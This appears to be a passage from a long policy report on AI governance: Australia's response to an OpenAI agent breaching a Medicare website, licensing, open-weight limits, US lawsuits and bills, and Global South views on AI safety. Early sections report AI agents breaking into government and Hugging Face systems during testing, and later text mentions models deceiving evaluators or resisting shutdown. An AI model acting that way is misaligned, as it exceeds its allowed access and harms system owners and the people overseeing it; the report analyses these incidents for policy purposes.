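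In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was an actor that explained itself to a forum, which then passed judgement. But OpenAI largely chose the consequences, apart from the damage to its reputation. Australia was also unusually well placed to demand answers because it has a parliament, a cyber intelligence agency and a large market, all of which the operators of a small wiki lack.

Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. Charging OpenAI would be difficult because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to gain access or knew they had no right to it, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports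 that the review recommended looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. A similar offence for AI would require a court to decide whether the developer's controls were adequate, and the court would need safety research to do so.

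If Australian law had required OpenAI to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the agent would still have broken in, and OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to find out. A deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking for breaches, so a reporting law also needs a duty to monitor agents, which is a safety measure.

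Better monitoring would not have guaranteed disclosure. OpenAI could have caught the agent at dawn on 19 June, shut it down and told nobody. In the wiki case, staff had known for weeks, and the company still did not disclose the incident. Only control complete enough to prevent any breach would have removed the need for disclosure, and PM&C expects more such incidents.

Australia has so far promised more than it has enacted. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported on 10 November that the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and would create an AI safety regulator able to impose penalties. New laws would also allow independent evaluation of models.

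The newspaper listed mandatory reporting among the recommendations, but the text recommends only that the government "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) pointed out at the end of November.

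The recommendation would cover AI safety reporting "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and that open-ended wording matters for the accountability agenda. If the eventual law keeps only the two examples, a developer would have to report an agent that broke into a benefits office's computer systems, but not software that wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits.

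### Licensing frontier developers

A licensing law makes it illegal to train or release certain models without government permission. It has to define which models need permission, usually by their abilities or the computing power used to train them. It also sets conditions, such as secure storage and outside testing, and lets officials withdraw the licence if the company breaks them. Licensing appeals to frontier safety advocates because the state can act before harm occurs, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. It can also appeal to accountability advocates because the company has to justify its conduct to an official who can close the project down.

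But a licence also keeps competitors out. Suppose, for illustration, that getting one costs $50 million in testing, security and legal fees. That would add 0.5% to the spending of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but it would take a quarter of the budget of a start-up or group of universities with $200 million before it trained anything. The established firms would then have fewer rivals, and customers unhappy with their conduct would have fewer alternatives. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee in May 2023 to create a licensing agency, critics suspected him of wanting to keep competitors out.

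Supporters answer that small firms would never pay for a licence because only the largest training runs would need one. But a challenger would meet this barrier just as it became a serious rival. Governments could lower the barrier by paying for the tests and recovering the money through a levy proportional to each developer's spending.

A regulator can also grow dependent on the companies it regulates. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly see the test data developers choose to share, so a licensing office would begin by learning its job from the firms it licensed. PM&C recommends that Australia explore staff exchanges with frontier developers and encourage them to set up research there, partly to gain leverage over them. This is sensible for a country with limited expertise of its own, but it also gives the developers leverage over the government. An official who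 hopes to join a company may hesitate to ban its model, and a government that has worked hard to attract a laboratory could lose it by punishing the developer.

The law can deal with some of these dangers. A company might cite its licence in court as proof that it took reasonable care, so legislators could state that a licence is no defence against a claim for damages. They could also require officials to publish their reasons for each licensing decision, which would make it harder to favour a politically friendly firm.

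Such rules cannot remove the conflict entirely, because part of the safety benefit comes from stopping some developers. Safety advocates who want to slow the race may welcome having fewer developers, but for people who think a few companies already have too much power, this is the harm they want to prevent. Licensing is therefore the clearest case in which supporters of the two agendas want different things, even if they agree on every fact.

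Licensing also has to cover the right activity. The agent in the Medicare breach was running inside OpenAI, so a law that required permission only before release would not have applied to it. A training licence with conditions on internet access and monitoring might have applied.

### Limits on open weights

If a closed model turns out to help people attack power stations, its developer can block the requests, suspend the users or take the model offline. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once attackers have their own copies. Safety advocates therefore want developers to withhold the weights, or trained parameters, of models above some level of danger.

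Such a limit would make accountability research harder. With the weights, researchers can rerun a disputed decision, check a company's claims about its model and publish the results without asking permission. A hospital can also run the model on its own computers instead of sending patients' records to a foreign firm. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported that its agent had not reached patients' records. Australian investigators could look for signs of access on their own servers, but without the weights they would have needed OpenAI's help to rerun the agent.

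A ban on open models would also strengthen the companies that accountability advocates want to restrain. Businesses and governments that now run open models would have to pay for closed ones, in a market that three suppliers already dominate. Many developing countries would see the ban as a threat to their access to AI.

But openness can also weaken accountability. Suppose a teenager uses a modified open model to make sexual images of a classmate. The classmate may never find out who made them. The model's developer gave it away, perhaps under a licence that disclaims liability, and has no record of who used it. If the teenager had used a closed service, the classmate could at least ask the company to suspend his account, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. So an accountability advocate might support limits on some open models, while a safety researcher who studies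 the models' internal workings might oppose those limits.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers one way to narrow the disagreement. It asks policymakers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. By this test, banning an open model that is no more dangerous than a dozen others would have serious drawbacks and protect nobody. The case for a limit is much stronger when a model would be the first to give the public a dangerous ability.

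Even then, the limit may only provide time to prepare. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, whom an American ban would not bind. If one of them is likely to publish an equally capable model six months later, the ban gives hospitals and power companies six months to repair their software. That may be well worth having, but it is a reason for a temporary limit tied to a specific ability rather than a permanent ban. In the meantime, guaranteed access for outside evaluators, which both agendas support, would restore some of what researchers had lost under the disputed limit.

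### The American suits and bills

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability in law depends on what a careful person should have expected, so a court would have to decide what precautions a careful developer takes when testing an agent that can hack. The suit uses litigation, a familiar accountability tool, to address a failure to control an AI agent.

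A month earlier, on 14 October, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over harm to consumers, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

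In both sets of cases, a state argues that a company put people at risk by relying on poor safeguards, and a judge could compel OpenAI to produce internal documents that neither safety researchers nor consumer groups could get by asking. But the remedies would hardly overlap. A court might order age checks to protect teenagers who confide in a chatbot, or order test systems cut off from the internet to contain agents during testing, and neither order would address the other risk. All of these claims remain allegations, and the California case was less than three weeks old at the start of December.

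Congress is considering measures that would apply before anyone is harmed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a company that satisfied the federal regulator could still face stricter rules in California.

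The proposals differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which amounts to a licence for each model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

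The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering incidents like the two hacks. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the agents before their release, and Hugging Face was a third party harmed by an action OpenAI did not intend. The Act's wording covers the harms on the accountability agenda less well. A man whose delusions a chatbot confirms is its user, so he may not count as a third party. When an employer rejects a woman on a model's advice, the employer has acted, and the developer could argue that the model took no action against her. Unless the final text covers such cases, the people in the consumer suits would still have to rely mainly on state law.

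### Resilience as a third position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

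They recommend reforming institutions and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means society can withstand a failure or an attack and recover from it, whatever the cause. PM&C, for example, urges Australian agencies to replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet and use AI in their own defence. A better-protected Medicare website would have resisted both OpenAI's agent and a human criminal with a stolen or open model. Protecting it requires no licence, does not depend on what any laboratory discloses and gives the largest AI companies no advantage over their rivals.

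This makes resilience attractive to both agendas, and institutional reform could extend it beyond cybersecurity. A benefits office with enough staff to hear appeals quickly can correct an algorithm's mistake before a family goes hungry. Safety researchers will object that society cannot recover from extinction, and that a system far more capable than the people defending against it might overcome whatever defenses they had built. Kapoor and his co-authors expect change to come slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If it comes faster, resilience will be less adequate even though people will need it more.

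Accountability advocates object for a different reason. If every hospital and government agency has to strengthen its defences because a few companies build dangerous agents, the public pays for a problem the companies created. OpenAI's offer to fund Australian cyber defences shifts some of that cost back to the developer, but the offer was voluntary, and Australia had no law under which to demand it.

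## Is the divide between the agendas a divide between North and South?

A small developing country could hardly expect the answers that Australia got from OpenAI after the Medicare breach. Because of inequalities like this, people often claim that in AI governance the Global North cares about frontier safety while the Global South cares about present harms and fairness.

Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) give a careful version of the claim in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the main AI risks in the Global South often have less to do with the system failures that worry northern safety researchers than with old patterns of "extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". Most southern countries use AI designed by companies elsewhere. When a product harms someone, the company's regional office is often the wrong place to complain, because its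 staff handle sales and daily operations. Governments that want to protect their citizens have to worry about driving away investment. Workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review violent and abusive material for AI companies, often with little or no psychological support.

These facts are about harms to people in the South, and governments do not always ask for protection from what harms their people. Anthony and colleagues also point out that marginalised communities in Europe and North America may suffer the same harms. They argue that the victims have in common a lack of power to raise the alarm and get redress.

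The accountability agenda comes largely from the North. Anthony and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, of which 58% began in Europe and North America. The count covered only 38 countries and regions, so the share partly reflects where the researchers looked. But AlgorithmWatch is European, the Ford Foundation is American, and the critics who answered the pause letter worked mostly in the United States. The 2023 dispute was therefore not simply between rich and poor countries, since most of the people involved were in rich ones.

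### What African governments say

The most detailed evidence about southern governments comes from Africa. For their July 2026 study, Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union.

They rated the documents by hand because the set was too small and varied for a computer to sort reliably. They judged each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. The tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", the last meaning that the document treated AI as a development tool that needed to be managed.

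They also sorted the governments into three groups based on their speeches and statements. Development champions present AI mainly as a source of growth, governance advocates put more weight on ethics and regulation, and strategic balancers combine strong ambitions for growth with some substantive discussion of risk.

Development dominated the speeches as it did the strategies, and only Morocco's speeches scored lower than "high" for it. Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become the continent's AI hub. Safety varied much more. These are the ratings for the African Union and the nine countries with both kinds of document:

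| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
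| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

The strategies of Senegal, Egypt, Benin and Mauritania also scored low on safety, as did Uganda's speeches.

In Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia, safety was less prominent in officials' speeches than in government documents. Only in South Africa was it more prominent in speeches. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than a government can carry out, so the speeches may be the better guide to priorities. But ministers at investment conferences have good reason to talk about growth, regardless of what their officials are doing about risk.

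### Which risks African governments mean

Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety into proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety covers harms from existing systems that a national regulator can at least partly manage, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural safety covers larger, slower dangers: a few states or companies gaining power through AI, democratic accountability and human oversight weakening, and advanced systems pursuing goals at odds with human welfare. African governments' discussions of safety were overwhelmingly about proximate harms.

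This supports part of the common claim, since most of those harms are on the accountability agenda. But southern governments put development well ahead of present harms, while the claim implies that they care most about those harms.

The finding on structural safety is harder to interpret because the category mixes the two agendas. It covers both superhuman systems with the wrong goals, which is a frontier-safety concern, and the concentration of power, which is one of the accountability agenda's main concerns. If African governments neglect structural safety, they neglect a large part of both agendas.

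African AI strategies may neglect structural risks less than the study concludes. Kenya's strategy discusses platform power and data colonialism, the idea that foreign companies take a country's data much as colonial powers took its raw materials. Both concern concentrated power, which is a structural risk, but Iluobe and Selvan discuss them under proximate risks and later write that existing frameworks seem to give structural risks "no attention at all". The study gives each strategy a single safety rating, so readers cannot check how well it covers each kind of risk. Morocco is a further exception, since Iluobe and Selvan say it has done more than any other African country to stress the risks of advanced AI.

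One explanation for the pattern is that governments can afford to work on safety only after they have paid for clinics and schools. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete, because disinformation and job losses are already happening and large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. They add that proximate harms get more attention because they have identifiable victims and fit existing laws.

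Iluobe and Selvan did not rate any northern strategies, such as those of Britain, Japan or Canada, so their study cannot show how Africa differs from the North, or whether putting development first is particularly African or common among governments. They accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance. Britain, for instance, used the phrase "unleash growth" in the title of its announcement of a narrower remit for its AI Security Institute.

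The ratings are also less solid than they look in a table. They depend on judgement, and the paper doesn't report how often two readers agreed. The speeches come only from occasions when AI was the main subject, and language barriers kept some texts out. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the continent's most engaged governments. Iluobe and Selvan reasonably infer that safety gets even less attention elsewhere in Africa, but they did not test this.

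### Five governments at the General Assembly

Southern leaders beyond Africa disagree just as much. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by heads of state and ministers at the annual gathering of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. Some stated the development agenda in its usual form. For example, the prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide. Nigeria, Argentina, Barbados, South Africa and India took positions that are harder to combine.

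Nigeria objected to starting from AI's risks. Vice President Kashim Shettima, who delivered President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed that it could also transform healthcare, education and agriculture.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and attacked regulation itself, arguing that it lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate in advance, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. Limited liability directly conflicts with the accountability agenda. If an agent operated from Argentina broke into a hospital's computers, the law might restrict what the hospital could claim.

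Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for AI because AI will affect them all. In the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, she did not say how strict those rules should be.

South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also asked for a stake in the rules, but linked it to Africa's critical minerals. He wanted more mineral processing and technological development to happen in Africa. The AI industry needs these minerals, which gives South Africa bargaining power that Barbados lacks.

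India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. This is in tension with Mottley's request for common rules, which would restrict national choices. India had hosted the AI summit in February, and Jaishankar also promised to make AI part of its partnerships with the Global South, so he was speaking partly for a supplier of AI.

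None of these five passages mentions a person wronged by an automated decision. A General Assembly speech also has to cover wars, debt and the climate, so a few sentences on AI are not a full policy. Still, if the South were the accountability camp, at least one of the five would probably include a call for redress.

Frontier safety was also a concern in both North and South. Finland and Norway launched the week's clearest appeal for it, a call for independent evaluation and pre-deployment testing that 22 leaders supported, according to the Norwegian government. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but warned that a slowdown must not let a few countries or companies control access.

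Even one government can be hard to place. In the same week as Shettima's speech, Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026) reported, the head of Nigeria's technology agency, Kashifu Inuwa, urged world leaders to take a more inclusive approach to AI and warned that new technologies must not deepen inequality. Nigeria's national strategy, which includes a formal framework for assessing risks, is one of the two that Iluobe and Selvan rated high on safety. Someone who read only the strategy would put Nigeria among the most safety-minded governments in Africa, a conclusion that Shettima's speech alone would not support.

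### Southern governments and their critics

Many campaigners and researchers in the South want things their governments resist. Under India's AI governance guidelines, regulators should support innovation, promote technical ways of enforcing rules and "avoid compliance-heavy regimes". The AI Now Institute objects that this leaves governance to a mix of computer code and unenforceable voluntary promises.

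*AI Governance from the South*, a brief by the Indian non-profit IT for Change, takes a much firmer line and discusses "redlines" for AI. It grew out of a roundtable that IT for Change held with groups including Derechos Digitales in Latin America, Research ICT Africa, and EngageMedia in Asia. The brief is also part of a wider plan for AI that supports meaningful work and diversified economies, so these campaigners have a development agenda too, but theirs includes limits on what AI may do.

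The conflict is sharpest over surveillance. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reports that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists distrust the cameras because of the government's human rights record. In Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, activists fear that similar cameras could be used to spy on people. A government can ask for a fairer share of AI in New York and then use what it gets to watch its opponents at home. The development and accountability agendas then conflict within a single southern country, and the victims may look to foreign courts or companies for help.

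### Southern programmes for AI safety

Several groups of southern researchers have adopted the word "safety" and broadened it, which suggests that frontier safety is not simply a northern worry. Deepak P. feared that whoever popularised the word would also decide what it covered, and these researchers are trying to prevent that. In *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through Global Majority perspectives* (2025), the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo announced a Brookings series on how Global Majority countries define AI safety and question western definitions of it. *Geographies of Hope*, an article about deepfakes and surveillance in the Global South, calls for AI safety rules that take account of sexual images made without consent, which disproportionately target women, LGBTQI+ communities and racialised groups.

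Segun and colleagues come closest to a full programme. They group AI risks in Africa under malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. These headings come from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review best known for its treatment of advanced AI. Malicious use includes faked audio clips from Kenya's 2022 election, voice-cloning fraud and terrorist propaganda made with open models. Malfunction includes models that work badly on African data. Systemic risk includes the loss of call-centre jobs and the dumping of old computer hardware in places such as Accra.

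Segun and colleagues also list "loss of control", but they discuss it mostly in connection with armed groups. Militants in Nigeria and Mali have attacked military bases, and they worry that such groups could seize AI-enabled weapons. An army that loses such weapons to insurgents has lost control of AI, but not in Häggström's sense of a system that outwits its makers.

Segun and colleagues cite an index that found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, even counting efforts outside government. Kenya was the only country with all three of government frameworks, government action and non-government initiatives. The figure looks worse than the strategies that Iluobe and Selvan read in 2026, partly because the index's researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023 and partly because writing a strategy is easier than testing a model.

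Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan that begins with human rights, especially those of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms. The other four parts are an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation backed by tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. The forum would also negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of the continent.

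The institute would test models built in Africa and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well, which would be difficult because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The institute would also study disinformation and other social risks, combining subjects that Britain separated when it dropped bias from its own institute's work.

A second programme, spanning several continents, began in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch, at which the organisers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams work. The network announced five projects for its first year:

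- performance tests for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools used in healthcare.

None of these projects would show whether a frontier model can help someone build a biological weapon or whether it would resist being shut down. The network uses "safety" mostly for work that northern researchers would call ethics or accountability. One speaker at the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe". The missing penalty corresponds to the possibility of consequences, which Bovens treats as an element of accountability.

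The network's policy demands are closer to those of the frontier-safety agenda. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) summarises the network's requests to the United Nations, which include independent evaluation to supplement companies' self-reporting, and explicit attention to concentrated power. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal also called for independent evaluation. But evaluators would need instructions to look for both kinds of danger, and a southern network and a northern government might give them very different instructions.

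### Public opinion across countries

Public surveys do not fit the common claim well. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. Across all countries, almost equal numbers felt excited and nervous, and many felt both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on Ipsos data and several other surveys, reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI.

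The Ipsos figures suggest that people in the South are less wary of AI than people in the North, which one might not expect if people in the South cared mainly about present harms. The figures also fit the hopeful tone of most southern governments. However, they include little data on Africa, and Asia includes rich countries such as Japan and Singapore. Ipsos also does most of its interviews online, and such polls tend to miss poor and rural people in countries where many lack internet access.

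This may help explain why an earlier survey gave a different picture. According to Anthony and colleagues, the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll found in 2021 that distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. The poll predates ChatGPT, and people can be excited about AI and still distrust it, as when someone who lives fifty miles from the nearest doctor looks forward to an AI one but doubts that it will treat her well.

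Northerners who say AI makes them nervous do not necessarily support the frontier-safety agenda either, since they may be nervous about their jobs, their children or the end of the world. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the two campaign groups' tests distinguished between these worries, and they suggest that present harm matters more to Americans and Britons too. The common claim may describe some northern governments and researchers, but not their publics.

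### Whether "Global South" names one political subject

The evidence so far shows that southern governments disagree with one another and with their critics, and sometimes contradict themselves. In its essay on the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute objects that people routinely speak of the "Global South" as if it were one coherent political subject, and that the phrase also suggests backwardness and technological illiteracy.

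According to AI Now, southern countries are often rivals. India advertises itself as rich in data and as the world's "use case capital". Rwanda and Nigeria offer themselves as places where companies can expand, and the United Arab Emirates attracts technology firms that need money for infrastructure. All of them are competing for investment, and many offer access to their own populations as customers and sources of data. India also sells software platforms and services to other southern countries. AI Now argues that talk of solidarity can hide these differences, as well as who does the low-paid work and who gives up land, water and minerals.

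Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute makes the opposing case in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026). He argues that many of these countries have no realistic prospect of hosting a frontier laboratory, so they have to decide whose technology and rules to accept. An American-led alliance makes access to chips and computing power conditional on political alignment, while China courts the same countries with an offer that sounds more equal. Europe also depends on foreign AI, but it can bargain with ASML's chip-making machines, a large market and plenty of capital. Most of the Global Majority has much less to bargain with, and Schoemaker thinks its choice is being reduced to "accept this patron or that one".

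Shared dependence gives countries a common interest. If twenty small countries negotiated together over prices, access to data or the right to inspect a model, a company would find it harder to ignore them than if each negotiated alone. Schoemaker favours regional collaboration for this reason, and the African Union forum that Segun and colleagues propose would work similarly. Some scholars defend the label "Global South" on similar grounds. They borrow the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak's idea of strategic essentialism, in which people with many differences present themselves as one group to achieve more.

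But dependence on foreign AI does not follow the line between North and South. Schoemaker writes about "middle powers" as well as the Global Majority, and Australia, which has no frontier laboratory, experienced the effects of that dependence in the Medicare breach. China has its own laboratories and supplies other countries. According to Digital Watch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the research network's launch that AI's global north is "two countries and a few companies", a definition that would put nearly every government in the South.

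Governments with the same problem also do not always choose the same policy. Argentina and Barbados both depend on foreign AI, but Argentina responds by offering companies limited liability, while Barbados asks for rules that all states can shape. They are like customers of a single supplier, who all want lower prices but are each tempted to make a private deal. AI Now is therefore right that the South has no single position, though Schoemaker gives a good reason why some of its governments might choose to adopt one.

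### Two agendas or three

Most southern governments fit neither the frontier safety agenda nor the accountability agenda. If those are the only two options, Nigeria's speech seems hostile to safety and South Africa's remarks about minerals seem off topic. Both make sense if development is a third agenda. Nigeria fears that other countries' caution will slow its growth, and South Africa wants to do more than mine the materials for other people's computers.

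The difference matters in negotiations. A diplomat who thinks that the South stands for accountability might offer bias audits to win Nigeria's support for limits on frontier models, even though its vice president had not asked for audits or anything similar. An offer of computing power, training or guaranteed access to the restricted models would be much closer to what the vice president requested. It might still not satisfy Nigerian campaigners, who could reasonably want the audits as well.

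Three agendas describe the demands better than two, but countries do not divide into three matching blocs. Northern governments also pursue growth, southern researchers work on accountability and sometimes on frontier models, and Morocco's government stresses the risks of advanced AI more than many richer governments do. The position of a government or group depends on what it hopes to gain, what it fears and whom it answers to, and income per head is only a rough guide to any of these.

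Barbados's position, at least as Mottley put it, does not fit even the third agenda. She asked for a part in making the rules, which is different from access to AI, a share of its benefits or accountability in Bovens's sense. Barbados could receive cheap models, a reliable safety certificate for each and an office to hear complaints, and still have no say in what counts as safe or which complaints the office accepts.

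## Can a model pass its safety tests and still do harm in a developing country?

A safety certificate covers only the risks that testers thought to check. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) objects that international testing focuses mostly on one kind of danger. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

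She separates model risk from deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do wherever people use it, such as deceiving its evaluators or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with particular institutions, languages and people. A model can pass every frontier test and still harm people in a country whose courts, records or languages differ from those its developers had in mind. Similarly, a drug that is safe where hospitals monitor patients' blood can be dangerous where there is no laboratory.

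Orembo argues that the usual safety instruments presuppose working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Suppose a company publishes a report admitting that its hiring program works badly for some groups. If those institutions exist, a journalist may write about the report, a regulator may open a case, and a court may award damages. Without them, the company can publish the same report and face no consequences, because there is information but, in Bovens's terms, no forum. The difference is one of degree, since Orembo does not claim that northern institutions are perfect.

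A good local setting can also make a model more useful. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and save thousands of them from blindness. The screening worked because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment afterwards.

### Credit, identity and welfare

Orembo gives four examples of deployment risk but names no particular system in any of them. In one, credit-scoring systems shut out informal workers. A scoring model may rate a market trader as a poor risk because she has no payslip, even if she repays every loan. That mistake affects few people where nearly everyone has a payslip, but it could exclude most borrowers where most people work informally.

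A digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse could do harm even if its software never made a mistake, because anyone who distrusts the government would have to join or lose services. When the software does fail, people paid through the scheme may have no other way to get their money. India has paid wages under its rural employment guarantee through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a study by the research group LibTech India, which examined tens of millions of transactions and documented delayed and rejected payments.

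Orembo gives the example of an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal. Outsiders may find it hard even to examine such a system. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to identify which records belong to the same person. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

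None of these systems needs a frontier model, so an AI safety institute would probably never have looked at them. Nobody was required to test them, so they are not examples of systems that passed the wrong test.

### Antibiotics that became insecticide

Orembo's remaining example, medical translation, has the best evidence. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a sentence telling a patient what she had been given, it turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

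The panel's examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025). The researchers used Google Translate to translate English health texts into Tigrinya and Amharic, another Ethiopian language. For each language, they used 250 sentences of general health information and 250 from a Boston hospital's discharge notes for patients. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error would be, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

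Across the two languages, 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences failed to keep the meaning, compared with 38.5% of the general ones. One Amharic translation changed an aim to "wean down" a medication into an aim to cut off breasts. Another gave the dose as 500 mg twice daily for seven days but left out the drug's name.

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to get a wide range of errors. They selected them partly for their number of medical terms and partly for how much the meaning changed when the text was translated back into English. But the language also matters, since only 6% of translations into Arabic were inadequate in a small pilot. They tried to reduce errors by either having a language model simplify the English first or translating through Arabic. Both methods removed some errors but introduced others, and "antibiotics"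 still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya.

Orembo counts language failures as deployment risk, but this one doesn't fit the category well because the defect is in the model. Google Translate would produce the same wrong word in Boston as in Asmara, and a developer with one Tigrinya-speaking doctor could find the fault before release. The setting does affect whether the error causes harm, since a hospital with an interpreter may catch it and a clinic without one may not.

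The United Nations panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A developer that tests only in English could therefore miss a lethal mistranslation, or miss that the model will answer a request for help with a weapon in another language that it would refuse in English. Testing in more languages would serve both frontier safety and accountability.

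### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted independent audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in a decade, or ten to fifteen on a stricter definition, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

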